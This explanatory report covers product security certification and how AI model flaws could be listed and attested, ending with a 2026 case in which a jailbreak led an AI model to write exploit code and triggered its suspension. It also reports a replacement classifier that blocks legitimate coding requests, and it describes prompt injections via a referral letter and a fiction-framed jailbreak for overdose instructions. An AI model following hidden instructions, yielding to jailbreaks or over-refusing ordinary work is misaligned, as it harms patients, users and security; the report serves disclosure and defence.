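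EUCLEAK, a flaw that the security firm NinjaLab disclosed in September 2024, is harder to attribute to the limited scope of certification, because evaluators of secure chips routinely look for this type of leak. When an affected chip signs something with an ECDSA key, one step of the calculation varies in duration. An attacker who measures the chip's electromagnetic emissions can use this variation to recover the secret key and clone the device. NinjaLab reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025), which describes work to reproduce the attack, also calls the leak "long-standing" and "subtle".

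The practical danger was smaller than those numbers suggest. The CVE record, GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), states that the attack needs physical access and expensive equipment. It lists YubiKey 5 login keys with firmware older than 5.7.0 as affected. Some German identity cards contain the same family of chips, but heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that their online function was not vulnerable. Neither ROCA nor EUCLEAK was public when the laboratories did most of this work, so a certificate that promised only the absence of known flaws would have been true in both cases, even though the buyer had a weak chip.

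### Who pays the evaluator

Critics of Common Criteria attribute failures like these to the scheme's incentives. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compares it with an older American scheme, the Orange Book, under which the National Security Agency, which was responsible for protecting classified information, evaluated products itself. Under Common Criteria, the maker chooses and pays the laboratory, and will tend to prefer one that asks fewer questions and finishes sooner. A laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers, while the harm from a missed flaw falls on the product's users.

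Buyers may not object to weak evaluations if all they need is a certificate on file. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, argues that schemes such as Common Criteria were supposed to make risks more transparent but "ended up acting as a liability shield", particularly in government and banking. If a certified product fails, the official who bought it can point to the certificate. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007), a trade press article, notes that a maker competing on price may also find the cheapest and lowest level of evaluation sufficient.

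### When the wrong firms want the certificate

Lenient certifiers also affect who applies. When buyers can't judge quality, sellers of poor goods have the most to gain from anything that makes them look like sellers of good ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this on the privacy seals that websites display to reassure visitors.

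A seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to display it than untrustworthy ones. This follows from Bayes' rule. Let *t* mean that a site is trustworthy and *s* that it displays the seal. A visitor who sees the seal should put the chance that the site is trustworthy at P(*t*|*s*) = P(*s*|*t*)P(*t*)/P(*s*), which is higher than the visitor's starting estimate, P(*t*), only if P(*s*|*t*) > P(*s*|not *t*).

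Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised as a board member. Its automated systems entered a new email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed each download on a virtual computer to check for spyware. He compared the ratings with the membership lists of two seal programmes, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, for about half a million popular sites.

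| Group of sites | Number of sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The TRUSTe seal appeared on 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal. The result held when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

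Edelman attributes the difference between the programmes to how they checked applicants. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, while BBBOnLine required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But BBBOnLine's better result is based on three bad sites and was not statistically significant in his regressions. BBBOnLine was also slow, reported only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

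TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of Edelman's study, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, because a programme can improve each applicant and still attract a worse group than average. TRUSTe had a better objection, which was that SiteAdvisor measured something different from what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy practices, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman answered that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general.

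His result doesn't carry over directly to Common Criteria. A TRUSTe seal cost at most $7,999 a year and required little outside testing, whereas a Common Criteria applicant has to give a laboratory its product and documents. Some makers also apply because government customers ask for a certificate, rather than to overcome a poor reputation. But the high price of Common Criteria certification isn't enough to make the certificate informative, since a rich company with a bad product can pay it. Passing must be harder for a flawed product than for a sound one. An AI certificate based on suppliers' own answers would be much closer to a TRUSTe seal.

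### How well the safeguards work

Common Criteria has some protection against lenient laboratories, because a government body issues the certificate and can revoke a laboratory's licence. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which a licence had been revoked. The laboratories may have done good work, or nobody may have been watching them closely, although the researchers also report that stricter laboratories complained of losing business.

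The most striking failure involved card-payment terminals sold in Britain, several of which were advertised as having passed Common Criteria evaluation. On one of them, the Ingenico i3300, a criminal could cut a small hole in the case, hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs, and hide the recording device in a compartment at the back. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal under a scheme run by the banks' trade body, without government involvement. The researchers could not find out the laboratory's name and were refused a copy of its report. The case is weak evidence against the full Common Criteria process, but it is some evidence that government review and publication matter. The products with the ROCA flaw, however, had gone through the full process.

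Published certification reports have been useful mainly after someone has found a flaw. The researchers who extracted a key from Google's Titan login device used these reports to work out which other products shared its cryptographic code. This took half a day to a day, and Janovsky and colleagues later did a similar search in 15 minutes. But the laboratories keep their detailed tests and results confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat an evaluation to check whether it was lenient.

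Laboratories may also find flaws that makers fix before anyone buys the product. No public count of these exists, and a study of flaws in certified products counts only the flaws that remained. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and prominent critic of Common Criteria, told GCN (2007) that evaluation had some benefit and was "no worse than any other inspection process", but was not cost-effective. Both parts of his judgment are hard to test without knowing what the laboratories caught.

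In defence of certification, no certificate promised an absence of flaws, as RSA's commentary on ROCA points out. But the people who rely on a certificate have often not read its scope. Murdoch and colleagues describe banks that cited certification in disputes with customers over card fraud but withheld the reports that would have shown its limits.

Scope also mattered for the IBM 4758, a device in which banks store cryptographic keys. Its tamper-resistant hardware earned the highest FIPS 140 level, but the evaluation did not cover the software that controlled how keys could leave the device. That software blocked the export of a strong 112-bit key encrypted under a weak 56-bit one. However, an attacker could have the device generate two 56-bit keys, find both by trying every possible value (which took two days in 2001), and join them into a 112-bit key that the software treated as strong.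 The device would then export its other keys encrypted under this combined key, which the attacker already knew.

### When a certificate was worth having

The American insurance industry set up a joint testing laboratory in 1894 because it was worried about fires from electric lights. Insurers paid for many of the losses when a product failed, so they had a reason to want strict tests. Anderson considers these incentives better aligned, but not perfectly, since such laboratories also earn much of their income from testing fees. He adds that insurers' laboratories in countries such as Germany have withdrawn certificates for locks as burglars' tools improved, while American laboratories seem reluctant to withdraw them, perhaps for fear of lawsuits. If a certificate is never withdrawn, it becomes less informative as new methods of attack appear.

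A system's security also depends on where and how it is used. The Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Defense Department, proposed certifying a computer system's design and then certifying each installation, including the connected equipment and the operators' procedures. Murdoch and colleagues point out that Common Criteria covers only the design. An installation check might have caught the 4758's problem, because it would have examined the device with the bank's software on it.

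The hospital would therefore learn most from a certificate for the exact build on its servers, tested with the record-system connector attached and real staff permissions. The hospital or its insurer should choose the laboratory, and the hospital should have the right to read the full test results.

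## What counts as a known flaw in an AI model?

A laboratory that the hospital hires would need to know which flaws to look for. The CVE list covers the library that loads the model, but no equivalent list exists for the model itself. The CVE Program records weaknesses that attackers can exploit in named products, which excludes errors such as omitting a patient's allergy. Researchers have proposed wider definitions that would include such errors, and several registries collect reports of model failures, but the registries disagree about what to accept and none is close to complete. "Free of known flaws" therefore has a fairly settled meaning for the assistant's code but very little meaning for its model, unless the supplier and the hospital agree on a definition.

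### What each definition includes

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, quote the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. It is a problem in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that results from an exploitable weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information, integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that the system works when they need it. A malicious weights file that runs code on a hospital's server threatens all three. If the hospital's AI assistant leaves out a patient's allergy because the notes are long, the patient may come to harm even though nobody has exploited a weakness.

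Cattell and colleagues want a reporting process for such failures too. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. The intent is the model's stated purpose, including its users and expected performance. The scope is the range of inputs and uses the model is supposed to handle, along with its known limitations. Developers would put both in a model card, a document published with the model.

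The omission would be a flaw if the supplier had promised complete allergy lists in the card, but if the supplier had warned there that the model "may omit details from long notes", it could reply that the behaviour was expected. Makers of Common Criteria products can similarly narrow a certificate's scope to exclude a vulnerability. Cattell and colleagues try to limit this by extending the scope to common uses that the developer did not foresee, and by having an independent panel settle disputes.

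*FLARE-AI* instead defines a flaw as anything that permits a breach of an explicit or implicit policy. Including implicit policies helps the hospital, which can argue that any discharge summary should list allergies, whether or not the supplier wrote that down. It also gives the hospital and the supplier more to dispute, and the paper concedes that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves normative choices. A flaw can exist without an attacker or a victim. If a patient receives the wrong drug because of an omission, the paper calls that event an "incident".

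### Whether a model should have its own CVE

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that models should almost never have CVEs. It sorts proposed model CVEs into bugs in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data. It then applies two tests: whether the model failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no, because any model that people can access without restriction is open to the same families of attack.

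The example of the malicious weights file supports NVIDIA's position. Converting the file to a safe format or switching to another library removes the risk without changing the model's weights, so the CVE belongs to the library.

NVIDIA's argument about adversarial prompts is weaker. It compares them to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends a database carefully built queries to extract its contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that failed to clean up the queries. The comparison is sensible advice to put defences in the application, but it does not show that they will work. An application can reliably separate data from commands in a database query but, as the NCSC objects, it cannot do so in a prompt.

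In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks argues that the CVE Program should be expanded to cover more AI risks, because security teams everywhere already use it. The program has recorded vulnerabilities but not malicious components, so it excludes backdoored models and poisoned datasets.

The two companies disagree less about backdoors than about attacks that extract training data through a model's answers. NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately poisoned weights file may deserve a CVE, since it is a distinct object that people can track, though it would usually prefer to check where the file came from. Palo Alto Networks counts extraction attacks among the risks that a catalogue should cover, while NVIDIA regards them as normal model behaviour that the application must guard against.

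Two early decisions fit the line NVIDIA draws. Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE (CVE-2019-20634) because it exposed scores that an attacker could use to build a copy of its model, and the remedy was to reveal less. Researchers fooled Cylance's malware detector by exploiting a flaw in how its model judged files. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies and researchers handle vulnerability reports, published a notice about that flaw, but it did not receive a CVE.

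The CVE Program has been slow to form a position. It set up an AI working group in August 2024, according to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran. The group asked its members which cases should receive CVEs, and in January the CVE Board (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The Board discussed the need for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

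Keller reports that one of the group's early conclusions is that a prompt injection generally should not receive a CVE if it merely gets past a detector, but can if it exposes personal data or hidden functions. Suppose a referral letter contains hidden instructions. The flaw could qualify if they make the assistant copy another patient's notes into the summary, but probably not if they only get a draft past the hospital's safeguard classifier.

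### Prompt injections that received a CVE

CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab, is of the second kind. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue, a work item that only some users may read. The record in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists GitLab versions from 16.0 onwards as affected, with fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. A record from November 2026 covers a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI tool. It lists the faulty function and the patch, which arrived in version 2.53.0.

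A scanner can handle both records the same way as the one for the hospital's library, because each gives a product, a range of versions and a release to install. But the listed product is the application, not the language model behind it. A customer who installs the fixed release has evidence that the maker dealt with the reported attack, but no assurance that the model will ignore instructions that reach it some other way.

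Few such records exist. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 29 by mid-November 2026, but it counts only records that cite one label, introduced in 2024. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort a wider set of about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. About 1.05% were conventional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, like the library bug, and 0.52% involved attacks on AI itself. The second figure is less reliable, because if the agents wrongly labelled one in 200 ordinary CVEs as attacks on AI, those errors alone could account for nearly the whole category.

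The label belongs to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a page from the non-profit that runs the catalogue, groups four entries:

- failing to detect or handle inputs that someone has subtly altered to fool a recognition system (CWE-1039)
- failing to check what a generative model produces (CWE-1426)
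- building prompts in such a way that the model cannot tell outside text from the developer's instructions (CWE-1427)
- running a model with insecure settings (CWE-1434)

MITRE acknowledged in April 2026 that common attacks on AI are still hard to tell apart from the weaknesses that make them possible. The distinction matters because a repair has to remove the weakness, or the attacker will use a variation of the attack. In the library example, the attack is a malicious file and the weakness is a missing check on a length value. In the referral letter example, the attack is the hidden instruction, but the weakness could be the way the application builds its prompt, the model's training, or the decision to trust outside letters at all.

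CWE-1427 has not settled the matter. CIRCL's copy of the entry lists design, coding, training, configuration and integration as stages where the weakness can arise. It also includes guidance that a different entry may fit better when the text comes from an untrusted third party, as the referral letter does, or when the concern is a jailbreak. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record cites both CWE-1427 and a general entry for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

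### Why model flaws are hard to list

A missing check in a software library is a flaw, but a single mistake by an AI model may not be, because everyone expects models to make some. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for a routine update to the training data. A report is valuable if it describes an easy way to get around the filter. A developer may consider other outputs unacceptable even once. A model that omits an allergy from one in fifty patient summaries falls in between, and the hospital and the supplier may well disagree about what rate of omissions counts as a flaw.

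Developers' policies also differ. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* extracted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from vendors' disclosure policies. Attacks on models, such as poisoning the training data or copying the model, were eligible for reporting in over 80% of cases. Vendors were less consistent about failures in features such as content generation and dialogue. *FLARE-AI* notes that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme.

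OpenAI can issue CVE identifiers for its own products, but it excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from that process and asks people to report them through other channels (OpenAI, 2025). A company with a similar policy could truthfully attest to "no known vulnerabilities" while a jailbreak for its model was circulating widely on social media.

Even when people agree that something is a flaw, it may exist only in some versions or settings. *FLARE-AI* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which has several model families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need these details to fix a flaw, but most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Users of a hosted model often can't see which version they are using, and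 once the company changes the version, outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem.

The hospital would have to record the model's settings and the connector's permissions, as well as the hashes of the model's files. The permissions matter because a prompt injection that could otherwise only spoil a draft becomes much more serious if the connector can overwrite a patient's record.

A technique that works against one model may also work against many others. When Infineon's library generated weak keys, investigators could look for other products that used the same library, but a jailbreak may work on models from rival companies that share no files. Assigning a separate identifier for each affected model would fill the list with near-duplicates, as NVIDIA warns. With a single identifier for the technique, every buyer would have to find out whether it works on their model. Developers could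 help by telling each other, but *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that they share reports with competitors. The makers of the hospital's model may therefore not know about a weakness that another company has known about for months.

"Known" is just as hard to define, because a company can know about a flaw before its customers do. While OpenAI works on a fix, it treats a vulnerability report as confidential and asks the reporter to do the same. It may reserve a CVE identifier during this time, so a flaw can have a number before it has a public record. OpenAI also generally issues no CVE for problems on its own servers, so customers who search the CVE list may never learn of some flaws.

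A flaw can also become public before the developer knows about it, as when somebody posts a jailbreak online. *FLARE-AI* reports that recipients of flaw reports consider it critical to know whether the person reporting a flaw has made it public or is about to, but only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center include that question.

### Where people report model flaws

*FLARE-AI* compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to developers, and each accepts reports only about its developer's AI systems. The table lists some of the 12.

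| Reporting system | What it accepts | Required fields | Coordinates with other organisations | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents in OpenAI's systems | 6–9 | No | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | Yes | No |
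| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 6 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 | No | Yes |

Of the 12 reporting systems, eight coordinate with other organisations, nine allow public disclosure and three let reporters stay anonymous. The longest form, for MITRE's ATLAS project on attacks against AI, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form has seven. Short forms encourage people to report, but they may leave out what a developer needs to reproduce the flaw. The systems also classify flaws and harms differently, and *FLARE-AI* found no common machine-readable format for sharing reports. A scanner therefore can't combine these reports as it combines CVE records.

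AVID looks most like a CVE list for AI. It gives each vulnerability an identifier and a short description, and can attach several reports to one entry. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities on its website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The CVE Program published more than that on an average day in 2024. According to the paper, AVID focuses on the development phase and does not cover deployment. If the hospital's model is not in AVID, the most likely reason is that nobody has submitted anything about it.

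The supplier therefore has no single list to attest against. It could search the CVE list, AVID and the AI Incident Database, find nothing, and still miss a report in a developer's inbox.

Cattell and colleagues propose a public list of flaws in AI models, similar to the CVE list for software. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, written by Cattell, explains that their paper doesn't discuss the drawbacks of this process mostly because the process was untested. A hacking event at DEF CON 32 then tested parts of it. Participants received model cards that set out intent and scope, and submitted statistical evidence of flaws, with an independent panel to settle disputes. *FLARE-AI* treats the event as proof that structured outside evaluation is feasible at scale, though an organised event with prepared model cards is much easier to run than a permanent public list.

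The other direction is *FLARE-AI*'s own reporting tool. A reporter fills in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in total, and can send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. If people adopt the tool, news of a flaw in one company's model should reach other companies sooner. Its creators have tried it in sessions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The tool could supply entries for a list of known flaws, but it can't serve as that list because it keeps no central store of reports.

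### Five flaws in the hospital's assistant

The supplier can usefully attest to much more about some kinds of flaw than others. The table compares five that the hospital might worry about.

| Flaw | Is there an agreed test? | Is there a public identifier? | Is there a lasting fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Library bug:** a malicious weights file runs code | Yes, check the version or try a harmless test file | Yes, a CVE | Yes, install the patched release |
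| **Prompt injection:** a referral letter makes the assistant overwrite a record | Only for particular texts | Sometimes, a CVE for the application | For some consequences, but the model stays susceptible |
| **Jailbreak:** a user gets overdose instructions by presenting the request as fiction | Only for particular prompts, and somebody must judge the answers | Usually none | No, blocking one prompt leaves others |
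| **Biased error rate:** allergies go missing more often for patients who needed an interpreter | In part, since the groups and the acceptable gap are open to dispute | No CVE, though a registry may accept a report | Uncertain, since any change needs fresh measurement |
| **Fabricated statement:** a summary mentions a scan that never took place | In part, by comparing drafts with the notes | No CVE, though a registry may accept a report | No, but a careful doctor can catch some |

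The best repair for prompt injection may be outside the model. If the hospital removes the connector's permission to overwrite records, a hidden instruction can still spoil a draft but can no longer alter an existing entry. The supplier can attest to that permission setting and the hospital can check it, but neither is possible for a claim that the model will ignore every hidden instruction.

The laboratory can test for a biased error rate by counting omissions in each group, but outside reports of bias are harder to judge. Cattell and colleagues give two reasons. The person reporting the bias may have picked unusual cases, deliberately or not, and outsiders may be unable to tell. The supplier may also reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody else can verify. Even an honest audit can miss bias against a group that the auditor never examined. The supplier's letter could then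 be accurate about every group tested and still mislead patients who needed an interpreter, so it should name the groups and give the error rate for each.

Fabricated statements are easier to catch in a draft based on a patient's notes than in a general chatbot's answers, because a reviewer can check whether the notes support each sentence. The hospital still has to decide how much each error matters, since a wrong ward number is less serious than an invented scan.

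*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) suggests that organisations that build AI systems should issue their own identifiers for safety hazards if there is no central system. The paper warns that these identifiers could overlap and cause confusion, but considers them better than nothing. The supplier could then cite "hazard 14, omitted allergies" in its letter and give the test, the measured rate and the date. The supplier would have little reason to list embarrassing hazards, so the contract should let the hospital's doctors add entries too.

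## What happened when a model was withdrawn over one reported flaw?

The hospital and its supplier can agree in a contract which model failures matter and how serious each one is. The US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had no such agreement in June 2026, when officials learned of a jailbreak in the company's newest public model. About a day later, nobody could use the model. It became available again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard classifier and announced that the reported technique "is blocked in over 99% of cases". That announcement attests to only one known flaw, and it covers less than it first appears to.

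### From release to return

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, particularly against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defending software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

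Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, as a result, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

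Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that greeted Fable about once a minute, and he logged the first failure at 9:59 pm.

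On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases, and to report malicious activity. Fable returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos stayed restricted.

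### Whether it was a serious flaw

The government has made little of its reasoning public. Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the concern. In a public post quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026), Lutnick said only that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Gold also reports the government's claim that the jailbreak gave Fable capabilities on the level of Mythos. If that was right, the public could use Fable to get capabilities that Anthropic had meant to reserve for trusted partners.

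Unnamed officials also objected to how the company responded. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes one who blamed its "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "rather than dismissing [it] as isolated". The complaint has some merit, because nobody can tell within a few hours how much else a new jailbreak unlocks, and a pause limits the harm while people find out.

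Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had unlocked nothing special. In its tests, less capable models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight in all, could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These results come only from Anthropic. They also cover only the examples in Amazon's report, so they don't show whether the same technique would have worked on harder code, where Fable might have done something the other models could not.

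The main outside assessment comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. She read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* says that the researchers used open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. (Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only "previously known" vulnerabilities.) Moussouris concluded that Fable had done ordinary defensive work, that its guardrails had not been bypassed, and that any attempt to remove this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

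Moussouris has the right expertise, and she told *The Atlantic*, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Anthropic was not paying her. But her claim that there was no bypass is hard to reconcile with her own account, in which Fable first refused and later complied. Anthropic itself calls it a minor bypass. The company sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It says the technique unblocked only requests in this "safety margin".

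In a follow-up post from July, Anthropic says that finding vulnerabilities other models can already find is low-risk, but lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable should block. The exploit code in Amazon's report looks like the result of exploit development, unless one accepts Moussouris's description of it as a way to test patches. Writing it would breach Anthropic's policy, so Amazon had probably found a flaw, even if the flaw gave attackers nothing new.

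Anthropic's broader objection was that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. Jailbreaks are common enough for that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the Resilient Cyber newsletter, reports that a NIST scientist has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

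However, the government's standard seems to have been narrower than the one Anthropic criticized. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Under that standard, a jailbreak in a weaker model would not lead to a recall. Anthropic's warning would still apply to the most capable new models, and to more of them as other companies catch up. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process with clear rules and technical grounds.

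### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic's sentence about the repair is a more specific attestation than "free of known flaws" because it identifies one flaw and includes a rate. The table compares it with the six parts the hospital would want in its supplier's letter.

| Part of the claim | What Anthropic stated | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact and version | Fable 5 with the new classifier | A version number for either |
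| List of flaws | The technique in Amazon's report | Variations on it, and every other jailbreak |
| Date | 30 June 2026 | Whether the rate holds as the classifier changes |
| Conditions of use | None | Which products, programming languages and kinds of code |
| Evidence | A rate above 99% | The number of trials, who chose them, and what counted as blocked |
| Signer | The company | A named person who answers for the figure |

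The most important gap is under "list of flaws". The claim does not cover variations that differ enough from Amazon's technique, or unrelated methods such as the one that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have used to get past Fable's safeguards. As for evidence, readers cannot tell how much confidence the figure deserves without knowing how many trials it is based on. Anthropic adds that when the block fails, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker, but this too is the company's own judgment.

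When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration, so the user may still get much the same answer. This makes sense if the purpose is to keep people from misusing abilities that only Fable has. But the 99% describes what Fable refuses, which may differ a good deal from what its users can obtain. If a buyer in the hospital's position had a supplier that built the assistant on Fable, a letter about Fable 5 would also not cover the answers that came from Opus 4.8.

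Anthropic writes that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested "both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber described this as independent verification of the 99% figure, which Anthropic's sentence does not mention. In the terms that Brundage and colleagues use for audits, Anthropic's wording shows that CAISI evaluated the safeguards, but not that it verified the claim. CAISI also praised the old safeguards, which Amazon's technique had got past, so its praise is poor evidence that the repair worked. The account of CAISI's findings also comes from Anthropic, the company being tested.

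Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. This makes the 99% difficult to interpret, because a classifier that blocked every programming request would stop Amazon's technique at least as well. Even before the ban, users had complained that Fable was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. When the Resilient Cyber article's writer asked Fable for recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifiers triggered a switch to Opus 4.8.

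Moussouris had predicted this kind of drawback, and the outcome partly supports her. Anthropic could block the behaviour, but only by obstructing more legitimate work. Without a count of the requests blocked in error, nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix was worth it.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Much of the dispute was about how severe the jailbreak was, and Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to describe severity. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

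| Axis | What it measures | What gives a high score | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It speeds up even experts | Weaker models or common tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One technique serves many attacks | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the technique into a working attack | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
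| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, as Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because a particular output is dangerous enough by itself, because a fix is unlikely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with other open findings.

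Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the jailbreak found nothing else, it would have scored zero for breadth, and the total might have understated the danger. The graders could then have raised the level, since a hidden critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the grounds for doing so. If the same jailbreak produces the same answer today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, and the result is CJS-0.

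Publicity therefore lowers a score when it reveals the vulnerability and raises it when it reveals the jailbreak technique.

A relative scale is sensible for deciding how fast to respond, but it makes the truth of an attestation depend on other models. If a developer promised that its model had no open jailbreak above CJS-1, the promise could be false in June and true in December without any repair, because rival models had caught up. The promise would need to state the date of the grading and the tools the grader used for comparison.

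The scale would also have clarified the argument over Fable without settling it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, which would make it CJS-0. The government said it gave them Mythos-level capabilities, which would put it near the top for capability gain. Both sides would have known that they disagreed about one measurement, which testers could have made.

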